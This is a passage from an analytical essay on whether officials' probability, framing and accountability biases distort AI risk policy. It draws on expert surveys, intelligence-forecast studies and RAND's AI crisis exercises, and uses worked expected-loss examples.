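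Kahneman and Tversky also observed that people sometimes ignore very unlikely events. Many American householders on flood plains go without insurance even when the government subsidises it. Experience can encourage this, because a civil servant with a thirty-year career has a 74% chance of never seeing a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for reacting to how frightening an outcome is while ignoring how likely it is. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the median participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the median participant would pay $1 and $18. The odds affected what participants would pay much more when the outcome was losing money.

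Linde and Vis tested overweighting on Dutch members of parliament, who were less prone to it than students. There appear to be no published tests of the other two errors on officials, and most of the evidence for them comes from students and the public.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI-assisted attack on a country's banks and power stations would cost £400 billion. The government can prevent it by spending £4 billion on security and a delay to new AI systems. The precaution is worthwhile if the expected loss is greater than its cost:

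probability × £400 billion > £4 billion

The threshold is a probability of 1%. The table compares the better choice with the choice of an official who weights probabilities by the 1992 formula but otherwise calculates correctly.

| Chance of the attack | Expected loss | Better choice | Expected loss as the official feels it | Official's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £0.4 billion | Do nothing | £3.4 billion | Do nothing |
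| 0.5% | £2 billion | Do nothing | £10 billion | Pay |
| 1% | £4 billion | Either | £16 billion | Pay |
| 10% | £40 billion | Pay | £68 billion | Pay |

The better choice changes between 0.1% and 10%, so the government can't decide sensibly without a rough idea of the probability. An official who overweights small probabilities pays when she shouldn't if the chance is between about 0.13% and 1%. Elsewhere in the table, she exaggerates the danger but chooses correctly. An official who rounds anything below 5% to zero makes the opposite mistake. At 3%, she refuses to spend £4 billion to avoid an expected loss of £12 billion. An official who neglects probability makes the same choice in every row, and if she is frightened enough, she pays £4 billion to remove an expected loss of £0.4 billion.

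The threshold also depends on the other figures. If the precaution prevented only half of such attacks, the threshold would be 2%. The Delphi study has some information on how much precautions would help, since the experts estimated the risks again assuming that governments and companies took cost-effective measures. All the risks fell, but five stayed above 10%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

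If the loss were a hundred times larger, at £40 trillion, the threshold would fall to 0.01%, and even a 0.1% chance would justify the spending. This is why people who think AI could kill everyone often argue that the exact probability doesn't matter. But an official could use the same argument to justify almost any precaution against almost any imaginable disaster. She still has to ask whether the precaution would work and whether it would create new dangers. For example, a delay might leave hospitals without an AI system that could have defended them.

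### What is lost in the word "remote"

If the minister reads only that the chance of the attack is "remote", she can't tell whether to spend the £4 billion. Under the British definition of 2015, "remote" meant anything below 10%, so the expected loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly £40 billion.

The American definition of "remote" is 1–5%, and the precaution is worth its cost throughout that range. But the list has no term for chances below 1%, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 0.1% will probably also write "remote", and the minister will spend ten times the expected loss.

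If a new test of AI systems raised the analyst's estimate from 1.2% to 4.8%, the analyst would still have to write "remote". But the expected loss would rise from £4.8 billion to £19.2 billion, and a precaution that cost £10 billion would become worth buying.

Describing risks in words also makes them hard to combine. If ten separate attacks each had a 0.5% chance, and one £4 billion precaution would stop them all, an official who considered each attack alone would reject the precaution every time. But the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or nearly 5%, so she should accept it.

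The objection that numbers make a guess look like a measurement is a good argument against giving a single precise figure for an unprecedented catastrophe, but a weaker one against giving a range. "Between 0.1% and 20%, depending on the expert" is no more precise than the evidence allows, and the minister can see from it that her decision depends on which experts she believes.

### What to do when the advisers disagree

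Officials can find probability estimates unhelpful when experts disagree. In 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. According to Friedman's *War and Chance*, the answers ranged from 30% or 40% among teams assigned to be sceptical to 95% from the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit. Obama reportedly said that the discussion had produced "not more certainty but more confusion".

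A threshold can show whether a disagreement about probability matters to a decision. If Obama thought the raid was worth attempting at a 30% chance that bin Laden was in the compound, his advisers' disagreement did not affect his decision. If he thought it needed a 70% chance, they had to find out why they disagreed.

Suppose one adviser puts the chance of the £400 billion attack at 20% and another at 0.12%, the same gap as between the concerned and sceptical forecasters. An official who trusts them equally could take the plain average, about 10%. She could also average the odds on a logarithmic scale, as some forecasters do to keep one high estimate from dominating, and get 1.7%. Both results are above the 1% threshold for buying the £4 billion precaution, so she should buy it. If it cost £20 billion, the threshold would be 5%, and she should buy it under the first method but not the second.

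Reports of expert surveys often give the median, which doesn't show how widely the experts disagree. If five experts say 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 30%, the median is 1% but the average is 8.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives only medians for its catastrophe estimates, so an official should ask for the spread as well.

### Whether officials would be too alarmed or too dismissive

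The experiments on how officials respond to probabilities are little help in predicting how officials will react to these warnings. The hostage vignette used chances of 50% to 80%, and officials might react quite differently to a chance of 0.1%.

The large survey at the military colleges has a similar limitation. Many of its statements were true, so officials who gave a statement a 10% chance of being true looked too dismissive. If the researcher had asked about rare disasters, and only one in a thousand had happened, answers of 10% would have overstated the danger a hundredfold.

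*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* suggests that officials' readiness to believe whatever statement they are judging might help explain threat inflation, in which governments treat uncertain dangers as nearly certain. That readiness could make officials overreact to a warning about AI, but it may also make them too quick to believe a company's reassurances, such as a claim that its safeguards will hold.

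Practice may improve some judgments. The same article cites a study by Nicholas Miller of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in American intelligence estimates, which were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Analysts of nuclear programmes can eventually see which countries build weapons, but there is no series of AI catastrophes to learn from. Officials could still learn from smaller incidents, though experts disagree about how much those reveal about a larger disaster.

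A direct test would give officials the example above, with the loss and the cost stated, and tell each of them, at random, that the chance was 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Half would read that the £400 billion loss came from a failure of banking software, and half that it came from AI systems that had escaped human control. If support for the precaution rose with the probability in the first version but was equally high at every probability in the second, that would be good evidence of probability neglect. If support stayed near zero until the chance reached 10%, that would suggest that officials round small chances down to zero.

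### Patience with distant dangers

People often blame weak responses to long-term dangers on politicians' impatience, since elections come every few years. Impatience would raise the threshold probability at which a precaution is worth taking. If the £400 billion loss were ten years away and an official discounted the future by 5% a year, the loss would count as £246 billion today, and the threshold would rise from 1% to 1.6%. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the threshold would be 2.6%.

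Sheffer and colleagues measured impatience in 2015 by asking how large a future return on an investment had to be before people would wait two years for it. A higher figure means less patience. The average was 14.31 for members of parliament and 14.63 for citizens, according to *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*. The margins of error overlap, so there is no clear evidence that either group was more impatient.

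The results varied by country. Belgian politicians and citizens required the same average return, 14.03. Canadian politicians were somewhat more patient than Canadian citizens (13.81 against 14.85), while Israeli politicians were somewhat less patient than Israeli citizens (16.64 against 15.80). Politicians required a slightly higher return in the version that involved an election (14.65 against 14.00), but the difference could be due to chance. The analysis covers only 211 of the 347 politicians who started this part of the survey.

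The question was about waiting two years for a gain, so it doesn't show how much politicians would pay now to prevent a loss in 2050 or 2100. The question is more relevant to the warnings from Hinton and Christiano, which concern the next one to three years. If officials ignore those warnings, impatience is a poor explanation, because the harm would come before many of them next face an election.

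## Where the step from vignettes to AI policy fails

A bias that officials show in an experiment will distort AI policy only if the AI decision resembles the experimental task and nothing in government removes or reverses the bias. There are reasons to doubt both. The experiments' participants rarely decide AI policy, governments usually decide in groups, and officials put more effort into real decisions than into a questionnaire but have less information. Even when a policy looks biased, something other than bias may have caused it.

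### The few people who decide

Presidents, prime ministers and a handful of advisers make the largest decisions about AI, but researchers have tested Belgian members of parliament, Danish councillors and American colonels. Leaders may have reached the top because they have better judgment than these officials, or they may differ in some other way that matters.

Researchers can rarely test leaders directly, but Kertzer's comparison of elites and citizens provides indirect evidence. It covers 162 pairs of treatment effects from 26 studies. Each pair compares an effect among political elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers, with the effect among the public or an easily recruited group. The two effects differed significantly in 39 pairs (24%), though about eight would do so by chance even if the groups always responded alike. After Kertzer adjusted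 for the number of comparisons, 19 pairs (12%) still differed significantly.

If years in politics or the army barely change how people respond, a few more years at the top probably don't either. But two groups will also appear to respond alike if a treatment affects neither of them. Guntermann and Lenz reanalysed the data and found that only 28 treatments had significantly changed the public's answers and only 30 had changed the elites'. In 19 of those 30, the public responded significantly differently from the elites.

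The 63% figure probably exaggerates the gap between elites and the public. Samples of elites are small, so some treatments will have reached significance among them partly by luck, and that luck would not recur among the public. The figure also doesn't show which group the treatments affected more.

The results are more reassuring for well-established psychological biases, the effects that matter here. Guntermann and Lenz dropped placebos and merged similar treatments, which left 90. Subtracting one of their totals from another shows that 24 of these concerned established biases. The groups differed significantly in five of the 24, or in about one after adjusting for multiple comparisons. The studies could have missed real differences, since Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that political science studies have, on average, an 11% chance of detecting an effect.

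The evidence gives little reason to think that leaders are immune to these biases, but an average effect is a weak guide to one person's decision. The loss wording in the Asian Disease problem may have changed the choices of only about four in ten members of parliament, so an analyst who knew nothing else about a president should guess that rewording a similar choice would not change his decision. The result is more useful for predicting a vote in a parliament of several hundred members, where four in ten could easily change the outcome.

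### Staff, agencies and cabinets

A minister who misreads a briefing has staff who can correct her and colleagues who may disagree. Whether they help depends on the kind of error. Suppose each official's estimate is wrong by a bias *b* that everyone shares, plus a personal error that varies independently with a standard deviation of σ. If *n* officials average their estimates, then:

typical error of the average = √(b² + σ²/n)

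If officials share a bias of 10 percentage points and their personal errors have a standard deviation of 20, one official's typical error is about 22 points. A committee of ten reduces it to about 12, because the personal errors partly cancel out. A committee of a thousand would still be wrong by about 10, the size of the shared bias.

Voting can enlarge a shared bias. If the nine members of a cabinet responded like the members of parliament who faced the Asian Disease problem, each would have a 41% chance of favouring the gamble under the gain wording and an 80% chance under the loss wording. If they voted without discussion, a majority would choose the gamble 29% of the time under the gain wording and 98% under the loss wording. The wording would change the cabinet's chance of choosing the gamble by 69 percentage points, compared with 39 for one member. Voting shrinks the effect when most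 members stay on the same side whatever the wording. For example, if the loss wording raised each member's chance of favouring the gamble from 10% to 30%, the chance of a majority would rise only from about zero to 10%.

Real groups talk before they decide, and someone may notice a bias. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large group experiments on biases that can make people more hawkish: taking risks to avoid losses, thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it (reactive devaluation), and assuming that others meant the harm they caused (intentionality bias).

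In the experiments, neither groups with a leader nor groups of equals were significantly less biased than individuals, and diverse groups were about as biased as groups of similar people. This is the most direct evidence on whether group decisions remove bias, and it counts against the objection that they do. If American officials discount a proposal on AI testing because it came from China, a group of them will probably discount it too.

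The groups existed only for the experiment, however, whereas a cabinet's members know one another's habits, answer to different departments and can ask for another briefing. Discussion also helped development economists read a table of figures, but it did not help them resist the framing effect. Groups may therefore correct an arithmetic error in a safety test without changing a shared fear of losing to China.

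Advisers can also bring their own leanings to a decision. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues studied American presidents' deliberations with their advisers during the Cold War. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers accounted for the presidents' own views. This supports the critics' claim that one person's psychology doesn't determine policy, but it also suggests that a president whose advisers all fear the same danger will get little correction. For AI policy, an analyst would need to know who attended the meeting as well as what the president believes.

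*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* also reports mixed evidence on whether groups correct their members' errors. Some studies find that people with diverse views can correct one another, while others find that groups repeat their members' errors or make them worse. An analyst who assumes that committees always help, or that they never do, will often be wrong.

### Quick surveys and reviewed forecasts

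*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) provides the best evidence on whether analysts are as overconfident in carefully reviewed reports as officials at military colleges were in quick surveys.

Researchers studied reports that 15 analysts wrote for the Canadian government about the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal versions of the reports, the analysts had given their forecasts probabilities from 0 to 10 out of 10. Experts from outside the analysts' division then recorded what had happened. In a typical forecast, an analyst judged it "very unlikely", or 1 in 10, that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

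| | Officials at military colleges | Canadian analysts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,894 | 15 |
| Judgments | 63,130 | 1,514 |
| Who chose the statements | The researcher | The analysts |
| Review before the answer was final | None | A manager, and often other experts |
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.280 | 0.074 |
| Main error | Overconfidence | Underconfidence |

The analysts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of their forecasts. They were underconfident, since events they called unlikely happened less often than they forecast and events they called likely happened more often. The two groups' Brier scores are not directly comparable because the groups judged different statements. But the analysts did far better than the 0.240 they would have scored by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened.

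One possible explanation is that the analysts chose easy questions. Most six-month periods pass without a new war, so a forecast of peace is usually correct. But the analysts were more underconfident about the forecasts that experts rated as harder, whereas people normally become more overconfident as questions get harder. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up on 3,622 forecasts, also found underconfidence and no evidence that easy topics explained the analysts' skill. Still, the experts rated difficulty relative to the unit's other forecasts, so even the harder ones could have been easier than the survey questions.

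Mandel and Barnes could also have left out the worst forecasts by accident. Of 2,315 forecasts that did not depend on some other event, they excluded 372 because wording such as "could" or "might" was too vague to convert to a number, 381 because the outcome was ambiguous, and 48 for other reasons. Putting the vague forecasts back as 50% guesses raised the Brier score only to 0.097, and restoring the ambiguous ones instead raised it to 0.090. The exclusions therefore can't explain most of the gap between the analysts and the surveyed officials.

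Mandel and Barnes think that accountability made the analysts cautious. Analysts had to defend each forecast to a manager, who could change the number, and they knew that ministers might rely on it. They were also more underconfident when a forecast mattered more to policy, which fits this explanation. But Mandel and Barnes did not randomly assign accountability, and the analysts were specialists who wrote about regions they knew. Their accuracy could have come from expertise, and the review process could have caused their caution.

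Accountability had the opposite effect on Danish city councillors, who became more biased when they had to justify their answers. Both findings may be right. A councillor who supports private providers can justify an answer by arguing for a position she already holds. An analyst has to satisfy a sceptical manager who wants to know how likely an event is, and she gains nothing by defending a political position. If this explains the difference, review by a neutral office would help an AI agency more than a hostile parliamentary hearing would.

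A researcher could test what explains the gap by giving one group of analysts the same questions twice, first as a quick survey and later as part of a report that a manager reviews. A second group could do the same, with equal time for the report but no manager reviewing it. If both groups improved equally, time would be a better explanation than accountability.

The gap matters for AI policy because the two studies suggest opposite corrections. Mandel and Barnes improved the Canadian forecasts by moving them towards certainty, changing 10% to 0% and 90% to 100%. Friedman advises officials to treat a 10% judgment as closer to 40%. A minister who hears that an AI system has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident could change that figure to 0% or to nearly 40%, depending on which study she applies. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to copy their correction without first studying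 their own forecasts. Applying it to forecasts of catastrophe would be especially dangerous, since even a 1% chance can justify an expensive precaution.

She probably can't find out which correction fits her advisers. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are. She also can't assume that professional analysts are all like the Canadians. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites a study by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner of 99 forecasts by American analysts, who were overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall.

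Good analysis also helps only if leaders use it. The Canadian unit left its numbers out of the finished reports, so readers had to interpret words. The same article says senior members of the George W. Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq and relied on the intuition that American forces could easily stabilise the country. The survey results are therefore a better guide to how a few people would handle an AI emergency over a weekend, while the Canadian results are a better guide to how specialists would draft a licensing law over two years.

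### Exercises in which officials face an AI crisis

A vignette gives officials two options and their odds. In a real AI crisis, officials may not know what has happened, and have to work out their own options and guess at the consequences. This could weaken the biases, because nobody has worded the options misleadingly. It could also strengthen them, because officials who choose their own reference point and estimate the probabilities themselves have more opportunities to make mistakes.

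Crisis exercises come closer to these conditions. RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series called Day After AGI. RAND says participants play members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of the most senior national security officials, and recommend how the government should respond. Each exercise combines an acute crisis with a sign of where AI is heading, and someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*).

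Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 13 players per two-hour run. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total at hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes ten exercises about the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to create. The 119 participants included senior government officials. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025), participants prioritized faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan before any crisis.

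European and Canadian governments have held exercises too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals had used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office and a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, co-hosted a full day of AI scenarios. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios but calls its findings preliminary.

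These exercises can show which options officials think of, what information they ask for and which department they expect to take charge, so they can help test whether AI decisions resemble vignettes. Before participants decide, an observer could record whether they describe one option as safe and another as a gamble, and what they count as a loss. If officials facing the same crisis describe it in quite different ways, prospect theory won't give a single prediction for all of them.

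Crisis exercises are much weaker evidence of bias than vignette experiments. Each scenario starts with a crisis that the organisers have already decided will happen, so the exercise can't show whether officials would have ignored the warnings beforehand. Participants who have just played through a simulated disaster will also tend to wish they had prepared for it. Smith and colleagues' participants may have been right to want a response plan, but they would probably have wanted one whatever the chance of a robot insurgency.

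The organisers could measure a bias by randomly varying the briefing between runs. But each group makes one decision together, so 52 runs provide only 52 observations, even with hundreds of players. If half the groups read that the United States was ahead in AI and the rest that it was behind, the share choosing an option would have to differ by about 27 percentage points between the two halves to be distinguishable from chance. With ten runs, the difference would have to be about 62 points. RAND has now run enough simulations to detect a moderate effect if it used one scenario throughout and changed only the briefing.

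### Votes, lobbying and good judgment

In a hypothetical case, scientists warn a government about a dangerous type of AI system. Six months before an election, after several meetings with AI companies, the government postpones a law that would require a licence to sell such systems. The companies had described the law as a loss of national leadership, and an analyst concludes that a framing effect explains the delay. But ministers may instead have wanted to please the companies, or thought the law unpopular or badly drafted.

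The postponement is very weak evidence of bias, because all these explanations predict it. Suppose the analyst initially put the chance that bias was the main cause at 30%. If the chance of postponement was 80% under bias and 70% under the other causes, Bayes' rule raises her estimate only to 33%. She needs evidence that is likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others. For example, the cabinet might have supported the law a week earlier, when a briefing described the same facts as a gain in safety. If that support was six times as likely under the framing explanation as under the others, her estimate would rise to 75%.

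| Explanation | What should change the decision | Where an analyst could look |
|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | The same facts in different words | Successive briefings, or an experiment on the ministers' staff |
| Electoral interest | A different election date, or new polls | Similar governments with elections at different times |
| Lobbying | A change in the companies' interests or access | Records of meetings, and regions where the companies have no business |
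| Sound judgment | New evidence about the danger or the cost of the law | Minutes that state in advance what would change ministers' minds |

American states would be a good place to start, since many legislatures consider similar AI bills on different timetables. A researcher could compare legislators who face an election soon with those who don't. Election dates are usually fixed by law, so they should be unrelated to the merits of a bill. If support for safety rules consistently changed as elections approached, that would be evidence of electoral interest, but it would not rule out bias, because Sheffer and Loewen found that a reminder about voters also increased risk taking among politicians who planned to run again.

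Private documents can also help show whether an official misjudges the danger. A minister who tells her staff that the licensing law is needed but unpopular is not misjudging it. A minister who believes every reassuring study and questions every alarming one may be, though she could also be repeating what the companies told her. Lobbying may work partly by exploiting biases, so evidence that she met with a company doesn't rule out a framing effect.

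Sometimes the biased people are the voters. If they punish a government more for losing ground to China than they reward it for preventing an accident, a minister who wants to be re-elected may correctly conclude that she should choose speed over safety. Training her to recognise framing effects would not change that choice. Politicians can also be wrong about what voters want. Guntermann and Lenz cite a study by Steven Rosenzweig in which the public thought voters would reject candidates who supported political violence, while political elites thought that supporting violence might, if anything, help candidates. A government could likewise avoid AI regulation because it wrongly expected voters to object.

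### Policies with no agreed right answer

Critics can accuse a minister of bias whatever she decides about a powerful AI model. If she delays it for a year, one critic can say that a vivid story frightened her into neglecting probability, and if she releases it, another can say that fear of China has made her reckless. Both may only be saying that they would have decided differently.

If ministers release a model and nothing goes wrong, that doesn't show they were right to release it, because even a 20% chance of disaster leaves an 80% chance of avoiding one.

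A critic can still look for inconsistency without knowing the right policy. Suppose the minister spends £4 billion to remove a 1% chance of a £400 billion loss from criminal hackers, but refuses to spend £1 billion to remove the same chance of the same loss from an AI system acting on its own. Her choices are inconsistent unless she doubts that the second precaution will work or has some other relevant reason to treat the two cases differently.

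An official can judge risks consistently and still be badly wrong about the danger, and an inconsistent official can still choose the best policy. A critic who finds an error has shown that the official's reasons are unreliable, but needs a separate argument about costs and benefits to show that the policy is wrong.

Critics should apply the same test to themselves. An analyst who wants a pause and calls talk of a race a framing effect should ask whether she would also call talk of an AI disaster a framing effect if it left the facts equally unchanged. She could write down which behaviour would count as a bias before she learns what the government has decided, so that she doesn't pick a bias to fit a decision she dislikes.

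### Evidence, match and direction for each effect

The table rates the four effects by how strong the evidence is among officials and how closely the AI decision resembles the experimental tasks. The last column shows whether an analyst can predict which way the bias would push policy.

| Effect | Evidence among officials | Match to the AI decision | Is the direction known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing of gains and losses | Strong for legislators and development staff when the options are identical; very limited for descriptions of AI as a race or a safety problem | Weak to moderate. Descriptions of AI usually convey different facts, and real options rarely come with known odds | No. It depends on what officials count as a loss and which policy is the gamble |
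| Continued support for failing programmes | Strong for keeping an existing plan; weaker for the effect of past spending, because the experiments also changed the future costs or returns | Good for a programme that has had bad news and spent money it can't recover; poor for new programmes | Mostly. It favours continuing, although governments also cancel programmes too early |
| Motivated reading of evidence | Strong for Danish councillors; moderate for development staff | Moderate. Officials have opinions to defend, but safety tests rarely have a single correct reading | Only if the analyst knows which conclusion the official prefers. Opponents will err in opposite directions |
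| Errors in stating and reading probabilities | Strong for overconfidence in quick surveys; Canadian analysts were underconfident in reviewed reports; mixed for the effect of using numbers instead of words | Moderate for forecasts of ordinary events, such as a company's next model; weak for unprecedented catastrophes | No. Officials could exaggerate a small risk or dismiss it |
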